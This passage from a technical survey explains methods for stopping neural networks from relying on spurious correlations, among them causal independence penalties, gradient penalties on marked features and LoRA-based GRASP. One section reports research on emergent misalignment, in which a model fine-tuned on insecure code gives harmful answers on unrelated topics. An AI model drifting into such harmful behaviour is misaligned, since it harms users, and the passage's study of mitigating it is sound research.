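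Data collection can also create a correlation. Suppose a film dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films get that many only if they are excellent. Genre and rating will be correlated in the dataset even if they are unrelated among films in general. Inclusion is a collider, and its value is known for every film in the dataset, which opens the path through it. Comparing films with the same rating closes that path.

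The table gives the right requirement for each case. "Attribute" stands for the background, sentiment or genre that the predictor should ignore.

| Why attribute and label are linked | Path from causal features to attribute | Where to require independence |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the attribute | features → label → attribute | among examples with the same label |
| They share a cause | features → label ← shared cause → attribute | across all examples |
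| Both affect which examples enter the data | features → label → inclusion ← attribute | among examples with the same label |
| They are not linked | no open path | either |

The table assumes that the features cause the label. Often the label causes the features instead, as when a disease changes an X-ray or a reviewer writes a text to explain a rating. The first arrow in each path then reverses, so the label is no longer a collider in any path, and the same-label requirement is correct in every row.

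Data can show whether an attribute and a label are linked, but generally not why. The statistical tests that Kaur and colleagues found can identify the type of link only under special conditions, so a person usually has to specify it. This is easier than drawing a whole graph, but the person can still get it wrong. For example, Kaur and colleagues mention COVID-19 data in which patients who were lying down were more likely to be ill, and classify position and illness as sharing a cause. But if some patients lay down because they were too ill to stand, the illness caused the position, and the link belongs in a different row of the table.

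### Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization

Kaur and colleagues built a training method called Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM) on this table. In its first phase, a person states how each recorded attribute is linked to the label, and CACM looks up in the table which independence to require. If the data don't fit these types of link, the person supplies a causal graph instead. CACM then uses d-separation to check whether the causal features are independent of each observed variable, either outright or once other variables are known.

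In the second phase, CACM trains the network with a penalty for violating these independences. For an attribute that the label causes, the training loss is

prediction error + λ Σ MMD(P(φ | A = a, Y = y), P(φ | A = a′, Y = y))

Here φ is the network's representation, A the attribute, Y the label and λ the weight of the penalty. The sum covers every label y and every pair of attribute values a and a′. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how different two distributions are, and is zero when they are the same. For Waterbirds, the penalty compares waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land, and does the same for landbirds. If the attribute and label share a cause, the penalty compares examples without grouping them by label. The training examples need attribute labels, but new examples don't.

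When the data come from several domains, such as hospitals, CACM can make each comparison within one domain. This matters if the causal features vary between domains, for instance because one hospital sees more women. Patients with the same diagnosis would then differ between hospitals, and penalizing that difference would remove useful information.

Kaur and colleagues also proved that no single independence requirement is right for all four types of link. They did this by comparing the rows of the table. A shared cause rules out the same-label requirement, while the other two kinds of link rule out independence across all examples. They showed that if a predictor violates an independence that the causal features satisfy, some shift in how the attribute relates to the label will change its error rate. Any method with one fixed penalty must therefore fail on some dataset, which may explain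 why methods that do well on one benchmark do badly on another.

"Fail" here means only that the error rate is not constant, and the predictor might still do better than one trained without a penalty. The theorem also assumes that the features cause the label. For cases where the label causes the features, an appendix to the same paper lists independence given the label and the domain as a requirement that holds for all four types. If a disease causes the visible signs on an X-ray, for example, a fixed penalty could be right for all four.

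### Results on pictures and text

In coloured MNIST, the network sorts handwritten digits into two classes. The colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that reads every digit perfectly scores 75% in all three domains. A classifier that uses only colour scores about 85% in training, so training favours it, but it scores 10% in the test domain.

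Kaur and colleagues compared CACM with ordinary training and 14 other methods on this and other benchmarks. Small NORB contains pictures of toys in five categories, and the lighting is strongly linked to the category in the training pictures but not in the test pictures. The figures for birds are accuracies for whichever of the four combinations of bird and background had the lowest accuracy.

| What changes in the test | Ordinary training | Best other method | CACM |
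|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: colour | 30.9% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| Digits: rotation | 61.9% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Digits: colour and rotation | 25.2% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Toys: lighting | 65.5% | 66.7% | 85.4% |
| Toys: lighting and viewing angle | 64.0% | 64.2% | 69.6% |
| Birds: background | 66.0% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Birds: background and weather | 37.0% | 64.7% | 70.5% |

CACM has no advantage for rotation, which is unrelated to the label, because several other methods already apply the same requirement. With colour and rotation together, CACM beats the alternatives, but its accuracy of 54.1% is only slightly better than random guessing.

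The comparison was also uneven. On the digits and toys, CACM received colour and lighting labels that the other methods did not. On the original Waterbirds task, all the methods had the background labels, and CACM beat the best alternative by 6 points. For the version with weather, Kaur and colleagues also ran the other methods with both sets of labels. The best of them reached 57.7%, so the extra labels alone don't explain CACM's result.

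They selected models using data from the test domain. This is common on these benchmarks and treats all the methods alike, but a hospital that trains a classifier for use elsewhere won't have such data. The accuracies are therefore probably higher than they would be in practice.

Test-domain data also affect what we can learn from the wrong constraints. For the toys with shifted lighting, the results were:

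| Where the penalty requires independence from lighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 65.5% |
| Across all examples | 72.7% |
| Within each domain | 76.2% |
| Within each label | 79.7% |
| Within each label and domain (correct) | 85.4% |

All three incorrect penalties did better than no penalty at a weight chosen with the help of test data, although Kaur and colleagues conclude that incorrect constraints hurt generalisation. When they increased the weight of the within-domain penalty, accuracy fell below 40%, while the correct penalty gave similar results at every weight they tried. That stability may matter more in practice than the difference in peak accuracy, because without test data nobody knows which weight is best. The within-label penalty is wrong here only because the domains contain different toys. On coloured digits, where the domains don't differ in this way, it scored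 69.7%, almost the same as the full version.

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to predict from Amazon reviews whether a product had the tag "Clothing", and then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the text. The same-label requirement is correct for this task because the product affects what reviewers write, and it made the predictions less sensitive to the swaps. Requiring independence across all reviews was the wrong penalty, and it made the predictions more sensitive than training with no penalty did. It was the correct penalty for predicting helpful votes, where sentiment and votes shared a cause. Without a penalty, the vote predictor did worse than chance when the link between sentiment and votes reversed. The correct penalty improved accuracy under such shifts but slightly reduced it on data like the training set.

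### What the independences leave open

Satisfying the required independences is necessary but not sufficient for a network to ignore an attribute such as the background. Suppose each background has equal numbers of ducks and gulls. A network gives ducks a "waterbird" score of 0.9 on water and 0.6 on land, and gives gulls 0.6 on water and 0.9 on land. The distribution of scores is the same for both backgrounds, so the penalty is zero, yet changing the background changes every score.

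Exact cancellation like this is probably rare. Veitch and colleagues tested individual predictions by adding a marker that was correlated with a review's rating to the words "the" and "a". With the correct penalty, changing the marker altered the predicted rating in 1.4% of cases. With the mismatched penalty, the lowest rate was 2.8%.

In practice, the penalty can't act on attributes that nobody has recorded. Nobody could have labelled the source tags on the horse pictures, for example, because people had overlooked them. The penalty can also remove useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer review, which readers find more helpful because of its length. A predictor that must ignore every consequence of sentiment can't use length to predict helpfulness, even if length is informative in every domain.

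Experiments can supply further independences. If a programme hands out mobility scooters at random and thereby sets people's mobility, their mobility no longer depends on their health. In the programme's records, a network's representation of health should then be independent of its representation of mobility. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) presents RepLIn, a method that trains networks to satisfy such independences. In its experiments, networks lost more accuracy after an intervention when their representations of the variables that should be independent remained more dependent on each other.

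### Stating how a feature should affect the answer

Acting on the doctor's complaint about food habits requires training that constrains the sign of an effect instead of enforcing independence. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) presents a method in which a person specifies a feature's effect and a network is trained to match it. In the paper's example, a network that learns to predict body mass index from data on very active runners who eat a lot may learn that eating more lowers body mass, and then fail on people who eat a lot and don't run.

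Their method, CREDO, compares slopes. It adds this penalty to the prediction error, averaged over the training examples:

max(0, Σᵢ |∂f/∂xᵢ − gᵢ′(xᵢ)| − ε)

Here ∂f/∂xᵢ is how fast the network's prediction changes with feature i, gᵢ′ is the slope of the effect the person specified, and ε is a tolerance. The sum covers only features whose effects the person specified. If the doctor says that each point of food habits adds half a point of health, g′ is ½, and a network with a slope of −½ has a penalty of 1 − ε. If the specified effect is zero, the penalty reduces to a known penalty on input gradients.

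People often know only the shape of an effect, such as rising or U-shaped. In that case, Kancheti and colleagues choose a simple formula with that shape and pick the version that is most accurate on held-out data. This can reintroduce the spurious correlation. If the held-out people are also active runners, the most accurate rising curve for food intake will probably be the flattest one available, so the person's knowledge corrects the sign of the effect but biased data still influence its size.

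The person must also say whether the effect is direct or total. In the health example, the direct effect of a year of age on health is about −1, but the total effect is about −¾ because older people eat better. CREDO can enforce a direct effect without a causal graph, but enforcing a total effect requires knowing which features lie between the cause and the outcome and how they respond to the cause.

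In a dataset on car mileage, Kancheti and colleagues expected the effect of engine size to follow a falling curve. The ordinary network learned nearly the opposite effect, and its correlation with the expected curve was −0.95. With CREDO the correlation was 0.98, and accuracy fell only from 88.1% to 87.3%. Accuracy fell more for Boston house prices, from 88.2% to 85.3%. These results show that the penalty enforces the specified effects, but not that those effects are right. Kancheti and colleagues assume that the expert is correct and leave checking this to future work.

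They also added noise to the test inputs. With heavy noise, the mileage predictor was 79.7% accurate with CREDO and 68.4% without it, but with light noise the ordinary network did slightly better. The causal knowledge may not explain all of the improvement under heavy noise, since any penalty that makes slopes gentler tends to reduce sensitivity to noise. Repeating the test with deliberately wrong causal effects would help separate the two explanations.

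*CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet* (Frees and Pollack, 2025) replaces the person's statement with an estimate from data. In a set of film reviews, those containing "love" are 18.4 percentage points more likely to be positive. After adjusting for the rest of the text, Frees and Pollack estimate that the word itself adds only 2.9 points. They penalize the squared difference between this estimate and the change in the classifier's output when someone adds or removes the word.

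To test the estimates, they inserted "artichoke" into some reviews and changed labels to create a known effect. The best version's estimates were off by 10% to 22% of the true effect on average, but a version with a more complex classifier missed most of the effect. On online comments, the same model overestimated effects by 1.5 to 3 times. The method also depends on finding comparable texts with and without the word, which Frees and Pollack concede are rare among long reviews.

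A deeper problem is that the graph's arrow may point the wrong way. Frees and Pollack draw it from the words to the sentiment, whereas Veitch and colleagues treat a review as a consequence of the rating it explains. On the second view, adding "love" to a finished review doesn't change what the reviewer thought of the film, so the word's true effect on sentiment is zero. We can't tell which arrow is right from data on words and ratings alone.

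### Replacing names with letters in language models

Language models can rely on familiar associations when they should follow the logic of a question. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) assume a simple causal graph for such questions. In this graph, a question's events and logical structure together determine its wording, but only the structure determines the answer, so it should not matter whether a puzzle is about alarms or lung cancer.

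They enforce this by changing the data instead of adding a penalty. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, replaces each event with a symbol, guided by two or three human-annotated examples. A program then assigns random capital letters to the symbols, so "husbands set the alarm" might become "A = 1". The model trains on these rewritten questions, usually with worked reasoning as well as answers. Every new question goes through the same rewriting.

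Gui and Ji tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on yes-or-no questions from PrOntoQA, which covers logical deduction, and CLadder, which covers causal inference. Some questions had sensible content, some had events swapped to contradict common sense, and some used made-up words. With 100 training examples, the accuracies were:

| Test and training | Sensible | Against common sense | Made-up words |
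|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, original questions, answers only | 99.8% | 61.5% | 71.3% |
| PrOntoQA, rewritten questions, answers only | 89.0% | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| CLadder, original questions, with reasoning | 68.0% | 68.9% | 62.7% |
| CLadder, rewritten questions, with reasoning | 76.0% | 78.0% | 69.4% |

Rewriting greatly reduced the model's reliance on familiar content in PrOntoQA, but it lowered accuracy by about 11 points on questions that agree with common sense. Gui and Ji describe such losses as consistently within 3%, which is true only when the model trains on 90% of the data. At that level, rewriting still raised accuracy on PrOntoQA questions that contradict common sense from 74% to 93% when the training included reasoning, but it no longer helped on most of CLadder.

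On CLadder, the small model trained on 100 rewritten examples also beat the much larger GPT-4o on questions that fit common sense and questions that contradict it, but not on questions with made-up words. This result is partly due to GPT-4o-mini, which identifies the events and which statements affirm or deny them before the small model receives the question.

The assumed graph suits puzzles that contain everything needed to answer them, but it would be wrong for many medical questions. If letters replaced "age" and "food habits" in Hans's records, a model could no longer use the knowledge that diet doesn't change a person's age, and the data don't contain that knowledge.

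### Removing a correlation that nobody has named

All these methods need someone to say, or at least guess, what the model should ignore. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) try to remove this requirement in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. One of their test cases is emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In their explanation, the confounder is the dataset creators' request for code that hid its flaws, as a malicious programmer might write, which produced both the insecure code and a malicious style. In an earlier experiment, a model trained on the same kind of code presented as teaching material did not become misaligned.

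Their method, GRASP, trains the model twice. The first run is ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which learns a compact table of changes for each of many parts of the network. GRASP finds the strongest single pattern in each table, consisting of a direction u in that part's output and a direction v in its input. It then discards the first run and starts again. At each step of the second run, it removes the part of the proposed change g that follows this pattern:

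g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The model keeps whatever it already knew along these directions but can't build new reliance on them.

The approach assumes that the unwanted trait pushes the model in the same direction in every example, that the task is varied enough to spread over many directions, and that the trait is surprising enough to the original model to produce the larger changes. The strongest pattern should then reflect the trait rather than the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the error in finding the trait shrinks as the task becomes more complex or the trait more surprising.

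After ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, a 32-billion-parameter coding model gave misaligned answers 59.1% of the time, or 4.0% after excluding incoherent ones. GRASP reduced both rates to zero, while the model's success at writing insecure code, the task it was trained on, fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP cut misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5%.

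The third test used financial advice from Reddit, with 70% of the documents leaning politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.34 to 0.47, while with GRASP it rose only to 0.40. On a scale of 0 to 5, the quality of the model's financial advice was 1.69 before fine-tuning, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 after fine-tuning with GRASP, so on this measure it would have been better not to train on the Reddit data.

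GRASP needs neither a causal graph nor labels for the trait, but Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that plausibly meet its assumptions. They argue that when the assumptions fail, the method correctly identifies no spurious factor. That describes the theorem, which guarantees nothing in that case, but the algorithm as printed still removes the strongest pattern, even if that pattern is part of the task. The researchers suggest inspecting the patterns first and judging whether each one is worth removing. A doctor can immediately reject the claim "good food habits harm health", but a reader can't judge a pair of directions inside a network until someone works out what it does.

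## Training on explanations that name the relevant features

Anyone who looks at the horse pictures can say that the source tag should not matter, without knowing how it got there or drawing a causal graph. The learner then gets only a list of features that do or don't matter for a particular example. That isn't enough to recover a causal graph, but training on the list can correct a predictor that relies on a shortcut. In simple artificial tests, this undoes almost all the damage from the shortcut. In harder tests, the gains are smaller and depend heavily on how the training uses the list.

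### A penalty on the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned such lists into a training penalty. A person supplies a mask A, in which Aₙd is 1 if feature d should not affect the answer for example n, and 0 otherwise. The network then minimises

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙd × ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to class k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the usual prediction error. The second measures how much the log probabilities would change with a slight change in a feature marked as irrelevant, and these rates of change are called input gradients. The third term keeps the network's weights θ small.

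Suppose a classifier receives two numbers for each picture: s is 1 if there is a horse shape, and t is 1 if there is a source tag. In training, every horse picture has both and every other picture has neither. Two rules for the log-odds of "horse" then fit equally well:

| Picture | −2 + s + 3t | −2 + 4s |
|---|---|---|
| Horse with tag (training) | 88% horse | 88% horse |
| No horse, no tag (training) | 12% horse | 12% horse |
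| Car with tag | 73% horse | 12% horse |
| Horse without tag | 27% horse | 88% horse |

Prediction error doesn't distinguish the two rules. The penalty on large weights doesn't help either, since it is lower when shape and tag have a weight of 2 each. But if a person marks t as irrelevant, the second term adds 5.2 × λ₁ per training picture to the loss for the rule that relies on the tag, and nothing to the loss for the other.

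Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients for irrelevant features instead of enlarging those for relevant ones. When a network is confident, even its gradients for relevant features should be small, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 55%, while the same network scored 96% on digits without squares. Masking the squares brought accuracy back to that level.

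In another test on tiny images, two rules each predicted the class perfectly. One was that the four corner pixels had the same colour, and the other was that the three pixels at the top middle all had different colours. Without a mask, the network always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners made it learn the other rule. When the mask covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Masking the corners lowered accuracy when data were scarce, probably because the remaining rule was harder to learn.

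The weight λ₁ is hard to choose because validation data usually contain the same shortcut as the training data, so a weight that is too low scores well on them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the prediction error and the penalty are about the same size.

### Showing the model corrected examples

A person's correction can also change the training data. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) use this approach in explanatory interactive learning. When a person marks part of an input as irrelevant, a program copies the example, randomises the marked part and keeps the label. If the person marks the source tag, the model trains on copies of the horse pictures with random pixels in place of the tag. This imitates an intervention on the tag. The method works for any kind of model, including those without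 gradients.

One experiment tested corrections on pictures of clothing that contained misleading squares. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one corrected copy per picture and 85% with three. The gradient penalty also gave 85%. A program simulated the user and marked every misleading pixel correctly.

Schramowski and colleagues also suggest replacing the marked part with values from other examples of the same class, but if every horse picture had the same tag, this would put the tag back.

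They also applied a version of the gradient penalty to the horse pictures from PASCAL VOC. The heat maps no longer highlighted the source tag, but test accuracy on five classes fell from 78% to 73%. Accuracy can fall even when the correction works, because a model that uses a shortcut scores higher if the shortcut also works in the test pictures.

Their most realistic test was detecting disease in sugar beet leaves. Using images with many wavelengths of light, a network was 99% accurate, but it was relying on the gel under the leaves. After the correction, it scored 95%. When the researchers replaced the background with the average colour of the whole image, the uncorrected network fell to 50%, which is chance, while the corrected one scored 82%. In ordinary colour images, the penalty did not fully stop the network from using the background.

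### When the explanation improves more than the behaviour

A gradient describes what happens when a feature changes slightly, and a network can satisfy the penalty without giving up the shortcut. In the horse example, suppose the contribution of the tag is no longer 3t but a steep curve that stays near 0 until t is close to ½ and then climbs to 3:

3 / (1 + e^(−20(t − ½)))

In the training pictures, t is always 0 or 1, where the curve is almost flat. The penalty per picture drops from 5.2 to about 0.000004 (times λ₁), but pasting the tag onto a car still raises the probability of "horse" from 12% to 73%.

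*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) reports this behaviour in a small network with two inputs. The network's decision boundary did not depend on the irrelevant input near any training point, but it curved between the points. Strongly penalising large weights straightened the boundary, but such a penalty also weakens the network's use of relevant features. The paper instead proposes searching for the change to the marked features that most harms the prediction, and training the network to answer correctly despite that change. In the horse example, the possible changes would include adding or removing the tag.

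They compared the methods on images of digits beside a decoy of the same size, on the sugar beet leaves, and on skin lesions. In the skin data, a coloured patch appeared next to about half of the harmless lesions and none of the cancerous ones. The figures for leaves and skin are each method's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
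| Ordinary | 15.1% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Harmful changes to marked features | 67.6% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 96.9% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The two methods complement each other because searching for harmful changes is hard when a person marks many features. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that has one relevant feature, with noise of variance 1/K, and D irrelevant features, each an exact copy of the target in training. If training adds random noise to the irrelevant features, the relevant one gets a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, the weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature but only 0.02 for 400, and half a picture contains hundreds of pixels.

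The skin results also include a trade-off that the worst-group figures don't show. With both methods, accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 69.6%, but accuracy on cancerous lesions fell from 79.6% to 70.4%. A clinic might not accept that trade-off, even though the corrected network relies less on the patch.

In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) keep the gradient penalty but apply it to the largest gradient anywhere in a region around each example, where only the marked features vary. For the steep curve above, the slope is 15 halfway between tag and no tag, so the penalty detects the shortcut if the region reaches that far. Finding the exact maximum is intractable for large networks, so they approximate it by sampling, a guided search or calculating an upper bound. They report about 20% fewer errors than the best earlier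 methods, and an average gain of 6 percentage points in accuracy.

A network can also learn to satisfy one method of explanation but not others. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly explanations highlighted the misleading square in digit pictures. The gradient penalty reduced this score from 23% to 0% for input gradients, the explanations it directly controls. For LIME, which explains an answer by hiding parts of the input and fitting a simple model to the results, the score fell only from 60% to 32%. Yet the network's accuracy on digits with random squares was 98.8%, the same as for a network trained without the squares. Either LIME exaggerated the squares' remaining influence or that influence was too weak to change many answers, and a heat map alone can't show which.

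The most direct test of this problem is *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* by Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026). They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that matched the label, or a tint over the whole picture. Penalties on the model's explanations made those explanations focus more on the clothing, with average gains of up to 14 percentage points on a measure of this focus. But average accuracy when the shortcuts were randomised rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies of the pictures that showed only the clothing raised it by up to 4.8 points.

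Even these gains are probably overestimated, since Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the test with randomised shortcuts. The averages also include settings with weak shortcuts, where there was little to correct. The gains were largest when the shortcut was a square or background that matched the label most of the time. Showing only the clothing helped less with the tint, because the tint covers the clothing too. Combining several methods, which had worked well for Heo and colleagues, often did worse here than the best single method.

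The evidence suggests that changing the marked features during training works better than penalising the network's sensitivity to them, at least when a person can separate the shortcut from the rest of the image. The network's accuracy after those features are changed is also a better test of success than how plausible its explanation looks.

### What the explanations cost

Marking pixels by hand is slow, so most experiments use program-generated masks. Training can also work when only a small share of the examples have masks. Ross and colleagues could switch their network from one rule to the other with 50 annotated images, or 0.2% of the dataset, if they included some of them in every training step. Otherwise, they needed about 1,000. Ghitu and colleagues found that masks on 20% of the training examples were enough for their method.

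Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods and found that the gradient penalty needed only a few dozen masks on the digit pictures, while training on corrected examples needed considerably more. They also tested lower-quality masks. The table gives the change in accuracy from an uncorrected network, in percentage points. CDEP is a penalty based on a different measure of each feature's contribution.

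| Masks supplied | Gradient penalty | Corrected examples | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +19.9 | +20.0 | +18.2 |
| Incomplete | +19.6 | +6.7 | +17.9 |
| Arbitrary | +3.3 | +0.3 | +17.8 |

Incomplete masks hurt corrected examples most, because part of the misleading square remains in every copy. Many studies omit the check in the last row, which uses meaningless masks. CDEP helped almost as much with these masks as with correct ones, so its gain on these pictures can't come from the person's knowledge. The gradient penalty and corrected examples pass this check.

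None of the six methods was consistently best. One that rewards attention to relevant regions, instead of penalising attention to irrelevant ones, recovered most of the lost accuracy on digits but none on clothing. No method improved accuracy on a skin lesion dataset.

*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam et al., 2023) gives a theoretical reason why explanations can reduce the number of labelled examples a learner needs. An explanation rules out some of the models the learner might otherwise choose, and choosing among fewer candidates takes fewer examples. For instance, take a linear model with 100 inputs spread evenly over a sphere. If an explanation fixes the direction of the model's gradient to within 30 degrees, then by the paper's theorem, the part of the error bound that depends on the number of candidates is half as large. That part shrinks with the square root of the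 number of labels, so a learner with the explanation would need only a quarter of the labels to match its size without the explanation. However, the explanation may also rule out the most accurate model.

Their theorem assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution, so it doesn't explain why masks help when a shortcut stops working. If the tag still predicts horses in the test data, the most accurate model may well use it, and masking the tag rules that model out.

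### Asking only where an explanation is most useful

If explanations are hard to obtain, a program could request them only for the examples where they would help most. Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*. The networks classify graphs, which here are sets of linked nodes, not causal diagrams. One dataset contained 1,000 random graphs, each with one of two small patterns that determined its class. In training, purple or cyan nodes also revealed the class. The other dataset represented handwritten digits as graphs of linked patches, some of which had misleading colours.

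The training penalty is the share of the squared input gradient that falls on irrelevant nodes. Because it is a share, the network can't lower it by shrinking all its gradients together. With explanations for every training graph, average accuracy over four types of network rose from about 55% to 73% on the random graphs, where guessing gives 50%. On the digits, it rose to 30%, but the starting average is unclear because one network's reported accuracy is 0.2%, which is far below the 10% expected from guessing and may be a misprint for 20%.

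Younesian and colleagues then limited the number of explanations and compared four ways of choosing graphs. The program could choose at random, or choose the graphs whose class the network was least sure of. It could also look at the network's explanations and choose those spread over the most nodes, or those concentrated on the fewest. The reason for the last choice is that networks tend to learn simple shortcuts first, so a very concentrated explanation may point to one. The program requested 5 explanations in each of 20 rounds for the random graphs, and 50 in each of 10 rounds for the digits. These are the average accuracies over the four types of network:

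| Graphs chosen for explanation | Random graphs | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.9% | 28.0% |
| Least certain class | 63.0% | 24.3% |
| Most spread-out explanation | 58.9% | 28.7% |
| Most concentrated explanation | 59.3% | 28.3% |

Younesian and colleagues conclude that choosing by concentrated explanations succeeded most consistently. The averages give little support for this, since neither explanation-based strategy beat random choice by even one point on either dataset. The lead of the "least certain" strategy on random graphs comes mainly from one type of network. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 27 points on the random graphs. The comparison with full supervision is also uncertain, because the random graphs had one misleading node each in that experiment and up to 25 in this one. No people took part, because the "expert" feedback was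 the known correct answer. The study is better evidence that explanations can help this kind of network than that a program can tell where they are needed.

Letting the program choose which cases the person sees can also mislead that person. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, call this "narrative bias". They built a dataset with 25 small clusters of red points among blue ones and trained a classifier on about ten points. It found a few clusters and labelled the rest blue with high confidence. A program that selects uncertain cases keeps selecting points at the edges of the clusters it has already found. The answers and explanations it shows keep improving, so the person may come to trust a classifier that has missed most of the clusters.

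They propose showing the person a summary of the whole model and letting the person pick the examples. In their test with simulated users, this uncovered clusters that the program's own questions missed, but a real person might misread the summary. Another method also tries to find confident mistakes by choosing graphs with very concentrated explanations, but the program still makes the choice.

### Naming the feature in words

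An explanation in words can distinguish features that occupy the same pixels, which a mask can't do. In an example from Teso and colleagues, a red sports car is highlighted, but the reason for the answer could be that it is a car, that it is a sports car or that it is red.

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, tested this with agents that learn from rewards. An agent moves around a simulated room with several objects and must pick the odd one out, such as the only green object. During training it must also predict a sentence that describes an object's properties or explains why the agent's choice was right or wrong. A program writes these sentences, and the agent doesn't need them after training. Agents trained with explanations solved over 90% of these tasks, while those trained without them learned only partially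 in a two-dimensional version and stayed near chance in a three-dimensional one.

In the key experiment, the correct object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards were equally consistent with choosing by any of the three features. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature. Other agents received the same rewards but also got explanations that mentioned only one of the features, and they chose by that feature more than 85% of the time. Each condition had three training runs.

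The explanations gave the agents information that the rewards lacked, much as a doctor's explanation adds to patient records, so the agents could not check it. If shape alone had mattered outside the training rooms, the agents would have learned the wrong rule just as effectively from explanations about texture.

Lampinen and colleagues also let agents experiment to find the one feature that determined the reward in each episode. This feature varied between episodes. Each episode had four rounds. In the first three, the agent could use a "magic wand" to change the colour, shape or texture of one object and then see whether picking a unique object earned a reward. The wand did not work in the last round, which was worth ten times as much. To succeed reliably, an agent had to use the earlier rounds to identify the relevant feature.

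Agents trained without explanations never learned to do this, while those trained with them often succeeded, even in the harder episodes, where they had to change one object to make a different one unique. The explanations during training also named the feature that mattered, but in the test the agents had to discover it through their own interventions, so they had learned a procedure for finding a cause.

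Further tests narrowed down why the explanations worked. Sentences drawn at random from other rooms had no benefit, so predicting language was not enough by itself. Sentences about the right room that didn't depend on what the agent had done helped much less than relevant ones. Giving agents the explanations as input instead of making them predict the explanations didn't help, perhaps because an agent can ignore an input.

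It is uncertain how well this works for language models. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hase and Bansal in which training models to produce explanations did not improve their performance on language tasks, although retrieving relevant explanations sometimes did. Ghitu and colleagues extended their gradient penalty to the language model BERT, but that method marks words as irrelevant and doesn't use explanations written in sentences. Lampinen and colleagues' agents had no prior training on language and needed many repetitions of similar sentences. A pretrained language model has already learned what "shape" means, so it might need fewer explanations, but it has also learned other associations.

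### What a list of features cannot express

Marking a feature as relevant or irrelevant can't correct the direction of its effect. Ross and colleagues describe a model that had learned that asthma lowers pneumonia patients' risk of returning to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients who had it received better care. If a doctor marks asthma as relevant, the gradient penalty doesn't correct the wrong sign. If the doctor marks it as irrelevant, the penalty pushes its effect towards zero, although the true effect is harmful. Ross and colleagues left letting people specify the direction of an effect to future work, and Kancheti and colleagues later did this with CREDO.

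A mask can even introduce an error by hiding a confounder. Suppose a network predicts health from age and food habits, and a dietician marks age as irrelevant because patients can't change it. The network then predicts health from diet alone and learns a misleading link from the observed data, in which people who eat better are less healthy. With age included, it could have learned that good food improves health.

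A list also can't express mediation, where one variable affects another through a third. Age, for example, affects mobility only through health. If a network predicts mobility from age and food habits, both are relevant: around the age of 50, each extra year lowers mobility by about half a point, and each point of food habits raises it by a quarter. If the network also receives the person's health, neither should affect its prediction. A mask that marks both as relevant is therefore right for the first network but wrong for the second, even though the causal model is the same. Input gradients couldn't confirm that the first network estimates health as an intermediate step, because they measure only how its output changes with its inputs.

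## Training a network's internal steps to follow a causal model

Researchers can also train a network's intermediate steps directly, for instance to make it estimate health as a step toward estimating mobility. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this called interchange intervention training. It uses interchange interventions, which swap internal state between two inputs, as training examples.

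### From a swap to a training example

A researcher writes the causal model as a program that computes every variable. The researcher then chooses an alignment, which assigns each intermediate variable to a part of the network, such as a group of neurons in one layer.

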